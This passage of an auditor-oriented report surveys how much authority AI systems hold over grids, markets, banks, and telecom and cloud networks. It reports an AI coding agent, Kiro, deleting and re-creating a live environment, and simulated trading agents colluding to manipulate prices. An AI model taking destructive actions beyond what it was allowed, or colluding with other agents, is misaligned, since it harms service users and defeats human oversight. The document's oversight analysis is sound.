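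AI can control fleets of home batteries, vehicles and smart appliances more directly. Stewart and colleagues list products from GE Vernova, Uplight and Kraken that use AI to dispatch customers' equipment or to reduce demand at peak times. Such a product would normally count as acting alone within limits, since nobody could approve every change to thousands of devices. But a vendor's "AI-powered" label doesn't show whether a learned model picks the commands or only supplies a forecast to an ordinary optimiser.

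Software can control voltage by coordinating the regulators on a local network and the inverters attached to solar panels and batteries. The meter company Itron is adding NVIDIA processors so that AI models can run at the meter, and voltage control is one possible use. Itron's platform supports more than 13 million devices in total, whether or not AI controls anything on them.

Learned controllers that choose grid actions directly seem to be mostly at the research stage. Researchers have tried using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, to dispatch batteries, switch network connections and adjust generators automatically. A badly trained controller could push the grid past its limits, so developers train these models in simulation, and how well the models work depends on how accurate the simulation is. One compromise is to have a conventional physics-based program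 check each action that a neural network proposes. An auditor should find out whether that program can block the action or only log a warning.

The table places the main examples on the access scale. The levels follow from published descriptions, and the actual permissions could be wider.

| System | What it reads | What it can change | Who decides | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie (CAISO) | Outage requests, procedures, prices | Nothing on the grid | CAISO's reviewers | Advise |
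| Orca (SCE) | Manuals, tickets, device information | Nothing reported | Network engineers | Advise |
| Alarm tool (National Laboratory of the Rockies) | Alarms and forecasts | Data links and generation, if "yes" carries out the action | The operator | Act after approval, in the laboratory design |
| Entergy Louisiana's outage system | Smart-meter data | The routing of power, reportedly | Software, reportedly | Possibly act alone within limits |
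| Battery bidding software | Prices and market trends | Bids | Software, then the market | Act alone within limits, for bids only |
| Fleet controllers | Device data and grid conditions | Customers' batteries and appliances | Software | Act alone within limits |

Product lists can make AI's control of the grid look greater than it is. Stewart and colleagues put Genie in a category labelled "Detection and Optimization (Control)", even though CAISO describes it as advisory. They also have an entry for autonomous grid control, which covers software that changes protection settings in real time. Their example is a Google product, and they name no utility that uses it.

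### Grid rules and the cloud

The main security rules for the North American grid, the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, weren't written for AI. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them in the United States. Stewart and colleagues found no widespread regulation of AI in the electricity sector and doubted that rules would keep pace with its adoption.

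NERC published a white paper on AI in real-time grid operations in November 2024, before the Genie pilot. Since then, regulators have begun to encounter AI in ordinary audits. FERC staff's 2026 review of CIP audits raised the issue of AI tools' access under CIP-004-7, which governs who may access protected systems and information, according to *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* by Ampyx Cyber, a CIP compliance consultancy. Ampyx's *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline* reports that FERC approved a network-monitoring standard in August 2026.

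The existing rules don't fit AI well. Under CIP-010, a company keeps a baseline of how its systems are configured and tracks changes to it. But a supplier's update to a hosted model may not change that baseline, according to Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities*, so the company's change records can miss the update.

People in the industry disagree about whether the standards allow cloud services, which matters because many of the strongest language models run only in their developers' clouds. Kroposki's December 2025 slides list "Currently, no cloud service allowed" under a heading on NERC compliance. At the 2026 panel, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory said there are demonstrated ways to build cloud-based control-room applications that comply with the standards.

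Both statements could be partly right. The slide is a single line with no exceptions or explanation, and it may describe what companies believe they can safely do today. A demonstrated design shows that engineers think compliance is possible, which is weaker evidence than an auditor accepting the design at a working utility. The answer may also depend on what the company puts in the cloud, since a copy of old outage reports poses a different risk from a program that sends commands. The US Department of Energy published a cloud security profile for the energy sector on 1 December 2026, but it is unlikely to settle the matter. The profile is voluntary and mentions the CIP standards only once, according to Ampyx Cyber's *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile*.

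For now, developers mostly avoid the problem. Genie and its models run in OATI's private data centres, which already held CAISO's data. The National Laboratory of the Rockies wants a model that can run on a utility's own premises, even on a laptop. SCE's slides for Orca list a small Llama model with about 8 billion parameters. These choices keep data under closer control but rule out the most capable hosted models.

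The limits on cloud use also vary between utilities. Stewart and colleagues note that many smaller utilities have adopted cloud services quickly because they face lighter regulation than large ones. An auditor therefore can't assume that grid rules keep cloud-hosted AI away from an electricity company's operations, and first needs to establish which of the company's systems the standards cover.

### Operators' caution

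Rules are only part of the explanation. If software already does most of the reading, a system operator gains little from removing the person who approves an outage, and one bad approval could do serious damage. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper about early experiments at the system operator PJM, warned that AI's potential would "not be fully realized overnight". A CAISO adviser said in 2025 that he didn't want to overhype Genie, though he could see agents doing much more in future.

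CAISO tested Genie gradually before any integration. OATI met with more than 200 CAISO staff and created synthetic test cases, and operators then tried four agents one at a time. The panel also favoured comparing AI results with those from older methods, and opposed continuously retraining a model on live grid data.

Caution can also fade over time. Stewart and colleagues argue that dangerous actions, such as autonomous changes to protection equipment, may need manual fallbacks, while low-stakes tasks can tolerate more automation. This is sensible, but it depends on someone noticing when a low-stakes tool gains a new function. For the alarm tool, that step could be small, because the same yes-or-no question can lead to either a harmless calculation or a change in power generation.

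### Many small devices under one controller

Suppose an aggregator controls 60,000 home batteries, each able to charge or discharge at 5 kilowatts. One battery has a negligible effect on the grid, but together they can supply 300 megawatts. If the controller switches every battery from full charging to full discharging, each battery's output changes by 10 kilowatts and the fleet's by 600 megawatts.

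A large fleet can move as much power as the events that control rooms prepare for. RC West can declare a transmission emergency if, for example, the next credible failure could cause an unplanned loss of more than 300 megawatts of demand. One of its criteria for an "insecure operating state", which operators have 30 minutes to fix, is a predicted cascade of failures that would cut off 1,000 megawatts of demand.

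The comparison is rough. Demand across RC West's area peaked at about 124,870 megawatts in summer 2025, so 300 megawatts was about 0.24% of it. The grid also keeps reserves for sudden changes, and some batteries will be offline, full or empty at any moment. The same fleet might cause little trouble if it were spread across the whole West, but could overload local lines if it were concentrated around one city. A change spread over half an hour is also much easier to absorb than one that happens in seconds.

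A fleet controller can still be riskier than its size suggests, because fewer people can check its commands before the equipment acts on them. RC West gives its instructions to other companies' operators, who can question a strange order, whereas a home battery follows the setpoint it receives. A bad forecast or a faulty software update can also reach every device at once, so failures that would normally be independent happen together. Outsiders could exploit the same weakness, and Indu Nambiar of CAISO has warned that AI-enabled attacks on large numbers of vulnerable devices could affect the grid's reliability.

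Regulators have started to look at this concentration of control. FERC found in its 2026 audit review that affiliates and vendors, rather than the registered owners, held aggregated control of some generation. NERC's compliance plan for 2027 now lists aggregation of control as a security risk, according to Ampyx Cyber's *NERC 2027 CMEP Implementation Plan*. Neither shows that AI was in control, but whoever runs a shared controller could add AI to it without the owners knowing.

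The same reasoning applies to electricity demand. A data centre's power use depends on its computing work, so software that schedules the work also changes the load on the grid. In October, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reported that proposed NERC standards would cover computing sites of 50 megawatts or more connected at 100 kilovolts or above. The rules still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators. The 60,000 batteries in the example add up to six times the 50-megawatt threshold, although each home is far below it.

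An auditor should therefore add up the megawatts that each controller can move, across all the owners it serves, and record how quickly it can move them and where the devices are. The auditor also needs to know which people or programs can update the software on all the devices at once, because they may have more power over the grid than anyone who can open a single breaker.

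## What access AI has to financial systems

In finance, a command is usually an order to trade, an instruction to pay, or a decision such as refusing a loan. Software issues these commands in three layers: markets, where firms trade with each other; institutions such as banks, which hold accounts and lend; and the shared systems that move money and securities between institutions. In the first two layers, software acts on its own every day. There is much less public evidence about AI in the shared systems.

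### Trading algorithms

When a pension fund wants to buy a million shares, its broker typically uses an execution algorithm, which splits the purchase into many small orders and chooses the time, price and size of each. If the fund placed one huge order, other traders would notice and the price would rise. Other algorithms offer to buy and sell throughout the day and update their prices faster than a person could read them. All these programs act within limits, but nobody approves the individual orders.

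Many of these programs are conventional code, sometimes with a learned model that forecasts prices, so statements about "AI trading" are hard to interpret. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of *Financial Times* reporting. But big banks have used execution algorithms for years, so "AI" here presumably means newer models that would choose what to buy. An auditor should therefore ask which program sets each part of an order.

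Regulators also worry about what trading agents might do collectively. The same article describes a Wharton School simulation in which AI programs could end up manipulating prices without communicating, by responding to each other's trades. Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has warned that trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and make it harder to find a buyer or seller, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. The Bank is studying the problem in simulated markets where AI agents manage portfolios. Simulations can show that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it is in real markets.

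### Legal limits on automated trading

The main US control is Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. It covers brokers with direct access to a stock exchange or similar trading system, including when they pass on a customer's orders. The broker must check each order before it reaches the market. It must also control those checks itself, with narrow exceptions.

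The EU's rules are in Article 17 of its markets directive, MiFID II, and a detailed 2017 regulation known as RTS 6.

| | US Rule 15c3-5 | EU algorithmic trading rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Brokers with market access | Investment firms that trade by algorithm |
| Checks before an order goes out | Credit and capital thresholds; price, size and duplicate checks | Price limits; maximum order value and volume; limits on messages and repeated executions |
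| Emergency stop | The rule names no kill switch, but the broker must block orders that exceed its thresholds | A kill function that can immediately cancel any or all unexecuted orders |
| Monitoring | Immediate trade reports to surveillance staff; yearly review | Real-time monitoring, with alerts within five seconds; yearly self-assessment |
| Records | The broker keeps a written description of its controls; other rules cover order records | Order records identify the person or algorithm responsible for the decision |

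A 2012 SEC rule led to the Consolidated Audit Trail, a US database that tracks stock and option orders from receipt to execution or cancellation. The EU's requirement to identify the algorithm is especially useful for an audit because an account name alone may not show whether a person or a program made the decision.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a large US stock broker, lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its order-routing software. The software did not use AI, but the case shows what a program with permission to send orders can do when its limits fail. The SEC described the sequence of events in its October 2013 order against the firm.

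Knight's router took in customers' orders and sent smaller orders to the market to fill them. In late July, Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers. The code reused a flag (a marker attached to an order) that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on the servers. A technician failed to copy the new code to one server, and nobody checked the work.

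When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. A counter should have stopped Power Peg once a customer's order was filled, but Knight had moved the counter to another part of the code in 2005 and hadn't retested the function, so the server kept sending orders. Over 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering over 397 million shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning them, and its loss came to roughly $10 million a minute.

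The router's permissions hadn't changed that morning, since sending orders was its job. Several controls around it failed:

- The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block orders.
- No control compared the orders leaving the router with the customer orders coming in.
- Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
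- While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began running Power Peg too.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under Rule 15c3-5. The rule was already in force when the router failed, so a legal requirement to have limits is poor evidence that a firm's limits work. An auditor can get better evidence by submitting an oversized order in a test environment that matches the live one and checking that the gateway rejects it.

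### How far the trading rules reach newer agents

Rule 15c3-5 applies to orders regardless of what software produced them. If a language-model agent mistakenly tries to buy ten million shares, the broker's size check should reject the order just as it would if a person had mistyped the quantity. The EU rules are also broad, covering any computer algorithm that automatically determines details such as an order's timing, price or quantity with little or no human involvement.

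EU firms must test a trading algorithm before using it and again after a substantial change. This is harder when a supplier hosts the model, because the supplier could update it without telling the firm, leaving the firm running a model it hasn't tested.

The rules also apply mostly to individual firms. Suppose agents at 50 firms read the same news and sell the same bonds. Each order could be within its firm's limits, but the combined selling could still cause a crash. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June that existing frameworks weren't designed for autonomous agents and that having a person oversee every action was unlikely to be realistic. The Bank was considering circuit breakers or kill switches that could limit or stop trading across a whole market (Seers, 2026).

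The trading rules don't cover agents that pay bills or approve loans. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) plans a framework for agentic finance that would cover agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

### Fraud, credit and back-office work

Banks have long used statistical models to block fraud. When a customer taps a card, a model scores the payment's fraud risk almost instantly, and the bank's software can decline the payment if the score is too high. The model can't start payments, so it is much less useful to a thief than an account that can send money. But its errors can still affect many customers. If a bank handles ten million card payments a day and a bad update raises wrongful declines from 0.5% to 5% of payments, the bank wrongly declines 500,000 payments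 a day instead of 50,000.

*Agents of Change* (2026), from the trade body techUK, describes live use of AI agents to detect fraud in UK contact centres. An auditor would need to know whether such an agent can freeze an account or only warn the employee on the call.

In lending, a model may score an application while ordinary software applies the bank's credit policy. If the software approves a loan without a person's involvement, the combined system acts alone within limits, even though the model only outputs a score. The auditor should record who can change the cut-off score, because a change applies to every later applicant.

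A treasury agent manages a bank's own cash, for example by forecasting tomorrow's payments and proposing transfers to cover them. Banks commonly require one person to enter a large transfer and another to approve it. This protection is lost if the agent can do both, or if a second agent approves the transfer after reading the first agent's explanation. The auditor should check that the approval comes from a person who can see the underlying figures.

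### How often AI decides without a person

The most useful recent figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey conducted with the FCA and published in October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded, of which 105 completed the full survey, which asked about agents.

| What the firm's agents do | Share of full-survey firms |
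|---|---|
| Support decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a firm can have several kinds of agent. The last row represents only about two firms. No more than 9% of firms expected to use agents for sensitive activities such as executing trades, starting payments or approving customer outcomes, even counting plans for the coming year.

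These figures are shares of firms, so they don't show what proportion of AI uses run without a person. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) measured uses and found that 55% involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous. The 2% in each survey measures something different, so the match isn't evidence that autonomy has stayed the same. The 2026 agent figures also seem to exclude conventional trading algorithms, since automated trading is far more common than 9% would suggest.

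A June report by the Cloud Security Alliance has very different figures. According to CIO Dive, it found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents, and that 93% of those, or about 58% of all the firms, gave the agents autonomy. The gap is probably mostly due to how autonomy is defined. If it includes acting within predefined rules, the comparable UK figure is at least 46%.

International reports give auditors less information about who makes decisions. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found that 81% of surveyed financial firms were adopting AI at some level, which could mean anything from a writing assistant to a lending system. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has set out 12 practices for responsible AI adoption in areas such as testing and incident management, but these don't measure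 how much authority firms have given to AI. US regulators don't appear to run a regular survey as detailed as the UK one, and British results may not apply to American banks.

Firms may also know less about their AI systems than their survey answers suggest. In the UK survey, 94% of firms that answered the full survey had company-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered highly material. 凤凰网 reports that only 24% of firms said they understood third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances.

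Enterprise productivity agents and coding agents were the most common types. A coding agent can influence payments without having an account on the payment system if code it wrote later runs there.

### Agents that spend customers' money

Bank customers can now connect AI assistants to their accounts. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in May that ChatGPT can retrieve account data through Plaid, a service that connects apps to more than 12,000 banks. ChatGPT can read only the accounts that users choose to connect, and it has no access to the banks' internal systems.

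An AI agent needs more access to make payments than to read financial data. In April 2025, Visa and Mastercard both announced schemes for agent payments, called Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay. In both, the agent pays with a token instead of the card number. The token can be tied to a particular agent, and the customer can set conditions such as a spending limit. The customer's bank still decides whether to approve the payment. Cancelling the token stops the agent from paying without cancelling the card.

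AI companies have also added their own ways to pay. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that US users could buy things inside ChatGPT, through a protocol it had developed with the payments company Stripe (Fortune, 2025). A year later it launched Dots, assistants that keep working between chats. At first, a Dot on a personal account required a subscription starting at $100 a month. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*).

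OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a Dot that notices a price cut on a television the user has already bought, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. US subscribers can also approve purchases before a Dot makes them, through a feature called ChatGPT Wallet, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026).

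Dots might also be able to buy things without using Wallet. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that they can sign in to websites using a password manager, and many shops save customers' card details. An auditor would have to test whether Dots still ask for approval before such purchases, and whether the shop or the agent's own software enforces that approval.

When an AI agent makes a payment from a customer's account, the bank may see only an ordinary payment by that customer. Some institutions have restricted third parties' automated access to customer accounts, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The Financial Policy Committee considers it unresolved who is liable when an agent's transaction goes wrong. To determine liability in a particular case, a bank would need to know which agent acted, for whom, and what authority it had been given.

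### Settlement, clearing and messaging

When a customer of one bank pays a customer of another, the first bank sends an instruction through a messaging network, such as Swift for many international payments. A clearing system works out what the banks owe each other. Settlement then moves the money between the banks' own accounts, often at a central bank. In many securities markets, a clearing house stands between buyer and seller to protect each if the other fails.

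AI could have two kinds of authority in these systems. An AI agent in a bank's treasury might issue instructions to pay from that bank's account. AI software run by the settlement operator might be able to alter instructions, balances or the order in which payments settle, which could affect every bank in the system. Some settlement systems already use conventional algorithms to match payments that offset each other, so automated settlement doesn't by itself indicate AI.

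In November the Financial Policy Committee judged that the use of agentic AI in systemically important financial functions was still limited. Neither Business Quarter's account of that assessment nor DIGIT's account of the October survey identifies an AI system with authority to issue or alter settlement. This is weak evidence that none exists, because "limited" use is still some use and neither account lists the permissions inside a payment system. The best evidence would be the account registers and change records held by settlement operators, clearing houses and Swift.

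These accounts also don't rule out that a bank uses an AI agent to release interbank payments, that a fraud model holds payments before they settle, or that settlement software contains AI-written code. This evidence is therefore not enough to determine whether any AI can alter settlement.

The number of AI agents at an institution is a poor measure of their access to financial systems. Technology Record's *Agentic AI marks new operational phase for financial services* quotes the chief technology officer of the Bank of England, which runs the UK's main settlement system for large payments, as saying that the bank has 2,000 agents across 5,800 employees and expects to have 5,000. All 2,000 could be office assistants. An auditor would check whether any of the agents' accounts, or the accounts of the staff they work for, can reach the settlement system.

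### Many accounts compared with one payment system

Access to many customers' accounts doesn't give an AI provider control of the payment system. A provider whose agents can use a million customers' accounts has a million separate permissions, each covering one customer's money, and each bank can refuse a payment, apply a daily limit or block the agent. By contrast, someone who controlled a settlement system could stop everyone's payments at once, or interfere with payments between banks that had never dealt with that provider.

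AI agents that can move money from customers' accounts could cause a crisis if they acted together. Suppose two million customers of one bank use the same provider's agents, and each agent moves £5,000 to a rival offering better interest. The bank loses £10 billion in deposits. If this takes three months, the bank can raise its own rates or borrow, but if it takes an afternoon, the bank may run short of cash, even though every customer authorised the transfer and the settlement system worked correctly.

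Bank runs are already fast without AI. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day in March 2023, according to California's banking regulator. AI agents could make a run faster because they can monitor rates and news constantly and act without waiting for their users to open an app. The Financial Policy Committee has warned that autonomous systems could speed up deposit movements and leave banks and regulators less time to respond, even if each system does what its user intended.

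The risk that AI agents will cause a bank run depends on how many of the bank's customers use similar agents, how much money each agent can move without approval, and how quickly the bank can slow withdrawals. Requiring approval for each transfer helps only if customers consider the request. If two million customers see the same warning about their bank, most may well approve the transfer.

A shared supplier could also disrupt banks without moving any deposits. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that common technologies and providers are deepening the connections between financial firms. In the October survey, three companies accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. A faulty update from one of them could affect several banks at once, even if none of the banks' AI systems had permission to make a payment.

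## What access AI has to telephone, internet and cloud networks

AI systems already change settings on live mobile networks without prior human approval. Operators announce this themselves, but their press releases contain more about the results than about the systems' permissions. Cloud providers sell agents that can repair customers' systems, often only after a person approves the change. Much less is public about what controls the routes internet traffic takes.

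A mobile network has three main parts. The radio access network consists of the base stations that phones connect to. The transport network carries data between sites, and the core handles tasks such as checking accounts and connecting subscribers to the internet. A bad setting on one base station affects the phones nearby, while a fault in the core can cut off customers across a country, so an auditor needs to know which part an AI system can change.

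### Levels of network autonomy

Telephone companies describe their automation using a six-level scale from TM Forum, an industry association. TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) divides running a network into five tasks: setting the goal (the "intent"), monitoring, analysing, deciding, and carrying out the decision. A network's level depends on how many of these tasks software has taken over.

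| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | Helps with monitoring | All five tasks |
| 1, assisted | Carries out some repetitive tasks and shares the monitoring | Analyse, decide and set goals |
| 2, partial | Carries out changes under fixed rules; shares monitoring and analysis | Decide and set goals |
| 3, conditional | Monitors and carries out changes; shares analysis and decisions | Set goals and oversee decisions |
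| 4, high | Monitors, analyses, decides and carries out changes | Set goals, with some help from the system |
| 5, full | All five tasks, in every scenario | None of the five |

The TM Forum levels don't match the access levels used in an audit. A Level 2 system can adjust a particular piece of equipment without anyone approving each change, because it follows rules that engineers wrote in advance. In an audit, that counts as acting alone within limits. A Level 4 system chooses the change itself, but it might control only a few settings on a few antennas. An auditor who knows the TM Forum level still has to check what the system's account can change.

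### What a Level 4 claim covers

A Level 4 rating applies to one scenario, meaning one kind of work in one part of the network, such as fault management in the radio access network. An operator can therefore have two validated scenarios and run everything else at Level 2. Press releases rarely mention this limit (Telecoms Tech News, 2026). By June 2026, TM Forum had awarded 40 Level 4 validations to 17 operators, but in a TM Forum survey, only 21% of respondents rated their operations as a whole at Level 3 or above.

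Australia's NBN Co received the country's first Level 4 validation in June, for managing the performance of its fixed wireless service, which covers 800,000 homes and businesses. One of the main problems the system handles is atmospheric ducting, a weather condition that bends radio signals and slows connections. Ericsson (2026), which supplied the system, says an AI agent predicts drops in performance, finds the cause, then chooses and carries out a fix, which it can also reverse automatically. Ericsson doesn't list the settings the agent can change, so an auditor would have to get that list from NBN Co.

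Ericsson says the system works without human intervention "in the standard operational flow". How often people need to step in therefore depends on how often events fall outside that flow. TM Forum's Level 4 target for fault management is for software to handle at least 90% of fault types automatically, with people still reviewing some repairs. Telecoms Tech News reports that the research firm TeckNexus, which follows 50 operators, found none that had removed the human reviewer from exceptions. An auditor should ask what counts as an exception, how many there were last month, and who was on duty to handle them.

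### Systems that change radio settings

The Japanese operator NTT DOCOMO began using Nokia's MantaRay AutoPilot on its commercial network in June 2026. Staff set a target, such as a minimum connection speed in a certain area. As NTT DOCOMO's *DOCOMO Becomes First in Japan to Deploy Nokia's AI-powered MantaRay AutoPilot* (2026) describes, the AI then works through four steps:

1. It collects data on traffic and quality from the base stations.
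2. It decides which settings to change and when.
3. It sends instructions to an older Nokia system, MantaRay SON.
4. MantaRay SON remotely reconfigures the base stations.

The cycle can take as little as 15 minutes, which allows up to 96 rounds of changes a day. The older system ran once a day, and people had to work out which changes to make and whether they had helped. People can't realistically review each change at the new pace, so safety depends on limits that the software enforces.

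MantaRay SON would be a good place to enforce those limits, because the AI's instructions pass through it. For example, it could reject a change that lowered an antenna's power too far. The announcement doesn't say whether it rejects such changes. An auditor would also have to check whether they can tell the AI's changes from MantaRay SON's own in the base stations' logs.

Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian, which runs on Google's Gemini models, prepares the German radio network for large crowds. One agent searches websites and social media for upcoming public events. A second checks whether nearby antennas can handle the expected traffic and recommends changes, and a third carries them out. *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience* (Geelen, 2026) reports that the system triggered more than 100 such actions on its own at Christmas markets in its first month.

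During the February carnival season, RAN Guardian identified about 130 large events served by 611 mobile sites. It adjusted only the five sites that reached peak load. But it may have permission to change much more. Geelen said in an earlier announcement that the third agent can reallocate network resources and adjust configurations, which could mean only small changes in capacity or changes to almost any setting on a base station.

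Because the system uses public websites, outsiders also have some influence over the network. If someone advertised a fake festival, the system might prepare for a crowd that never came. Deutsche Telekom says that an agent verifies the information automatically, and the system also monitors real traffic, so a false listing would probably do little harm. An auditor could check by adding an invented event to a test copy of the system and seeing whether any settings change.

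### Where engineers still decide

DOCOMO's newest language-model agents have less authority than its older automation. Since February 2026, the company has used a group of agents to investigate network failures, using live data from more than a million devices, including base stations and core equipment. The agents identify the likely fault and recommend a repair to an engineer, so their access level, as described, is "advise". According to NTT DOCOMO's *DOCOMO Begins Commercial Deployment of Agentic AI System for Network Maintenance* (2026), they have more than halved the response time for complex failures. Preconfigured software already handled simpler failures, for which the company had an established procedure, without an engineer.

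Other operators are also keeping people involved. Converge Digest reports that AT&T's network agents can check recent changes, open tickets and propose fixes, but need a person's approval at certain points. According to TahawulTech's *What role will AI Agents play in network operations?*, BT's head of mobile networks, Reza Rahnama, thinks it is too early to let agents run a network without human checks because they might cause faults, and Swisscom uses them only in "very restricted cases". Analysys Mason's *Lessons from DTW Ignite 2026 that will change the rules for OSS* (July 2026) described many operators as stuck with trials that work in controlled conditions but can't move to live networks. The deployments at DOCOMO and Deutsche Telekom are therefore probably not typical.

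A repair in one part of a network can cause faults elsewhere. A Samsung engineer quoted in Fierce Network's *AI agents raise new control questions for telecom networks* suggests giving an agent a very narrow job, such as restarting one piece of network software, and testing its proposed actions on a simulated network first. This would contain most mistakes, but it would not help much if every call depends on the software the agent is allowed to restart. The auditor therefore has to check what each permitted action could interrupt.

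### Cloud agents that diagnose and repair

A cloud provider rents out computing, storage and databases from its data centres. Customers control what they rent by sending commands to the provider's management system, so an AI agent with the right account permissions can delete a database or open a firewall remotely.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, sells a DevOps Agent that investigates faults in customers' systems. At first, the agent could only view resources and propose repairs. Since 25 August 2026, customers have been able to let it create and change resources, according to AWS's *What's new* (2026). This feature is off by default, and to turn it on, a customer must first register a role, which is a set of permissions the agent can use. An operator must approve each change, and the agent then gets temporary permissions for that operation only, according to Classmethod's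 *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* (2026). AWS's activity log links the action to the person who approved it.

The agent's "read" access can include decrypting data, which customers have been able to allow since August. AWS can also change some permissions itself. In October it added two permissions to a standard policy for people who use the agent's web app, and customers who had attached the policy received them automatically. Both appear to allow only searching and listing, but an auditor's September list of the policy's permissions would have been out of date by November.

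Microsoft's equivalent, the Azure SRE Agent, has a review mode, in which it proposes an action and waits for approval, and an autonomous mode, in which it acts without approval. Separate permissions limit what the agent can reach. Microsoft says that, with enough permission, it can do anything a person can do through Azure's command line. The company recommends review mode for incidents in live systems and autonomous mode for test systems. It also suggests watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then switching to autonomous mode for the kinds of action that staff consistently approve.

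That advice is reasonable if staff examine the proposals. If they approve everything because they are busy, a month of approvals is weak evidence that the agent is safe. In a February 2026 demonstration by Microsoft, a website could not reach its database because someone had disabled public access to the database. After a person clicked to approve, the agent restored the connection by turning public access back on and adding a firewall rule. In a real company, someone might have disabled public access on purpose, and the person approving the change needs to know whether they did before clicking.

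### Amazon's Kiro interruption

In December 2025 an AWS service was interrupted after engineers let an AI coding agent called Kiro fix a problem. The *Financial Times* reported this in February 2026, citing four unnamed people familiar with the matter. Kiro's solution was to "delete and re-create the environment" it was working on, according to the newspaper's account in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

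Employees told the newspaper that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave the tools the same permissions. A second person would normally have had to approve such a change, but the engineer didn't need approval. Amazon replied that Kiro requests authorisation by default and that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected", according to *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*.

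In its public response, Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon said it had received no customer inquiries about it. The company has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

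Both accounts say that the permissions were too broad, and Amazon's new rule suggests that a second reviewer was missing. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment, but this doesn't show whether Kiro made a bad choice, because a permission only makes a mistake possible. Amazon's response doesn't describe what Kiro did. An auditor would need the role's settings on that day, the log of Kiro's commands, and the instructions the engineer gave it.

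The newspaper also reported a second outage involving an AI tool, but Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Amazon had earlier told the newspaper that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service, so the disagreement may partly be about what counts as affecting AWS. In March, after further reports about outages on its shopping site, Amazon said that only one of the site's recent incidents had involved AI tools. It said the cause of that incident was unrelated to AI, and that its systems had let an engineering team's error spread further than it should have.

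Nobody has reported that Kiro stole a password or bypassed a security control, so the problem was that its role allowed too much. The remedy is to narrow that role and require a second approval for destructive changes. After a break-in, the operator would instead have to find out how the intruder got in, cancel the credentials they used and look for other systems they reached. Cancelling Kiro's credentials would have helped little if the next tool received the same role.

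A break-in may leave failed logins or an unfamiliar address in the log, while Kiro's deletion would probably have looked like an ordinary command from an engineer's account. An auditor who searches only for intruders would miss it. It is better to check in advance which roles can delete live systems and whether each holder needs that power.

### Internet routes and domain names

Reaching a service on the internet depends on two systems. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange information about which addresses they can deliver traffic to. The domain name system (DNS) translates a name such as example.com into a numerical address. If either system has wrong information, a service can become unreachable while its computers are still running.

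On 4 October 2021, Facebook suffered an outage that began during routine maintenance and involved no AI. Santosh Janardhan, who ran Facebook's infrastructure, wrote in the company's account the next day that a command meant to measure the spare capacity of its backbone, the network between its data centres, had disconnected the whole backbone instead. Facebook had a tool that should have stopped the command, but a bug prevented it from doing so.

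Conventional automation then made things worse. Facebook had programmed its DNS servers to withdraw their BGP routes if they couldn't contact the data centres, since that normally meant their own connection was faulty. With the backbone down, they all withdrew their routes at once. The servers still worked, but nobody could reach them, and Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were offline for about six hours. Engineers couldn't use their normal remote access, and the loss of DNS broke many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate. They had to travel to the data centres, where physical security slowed them down.

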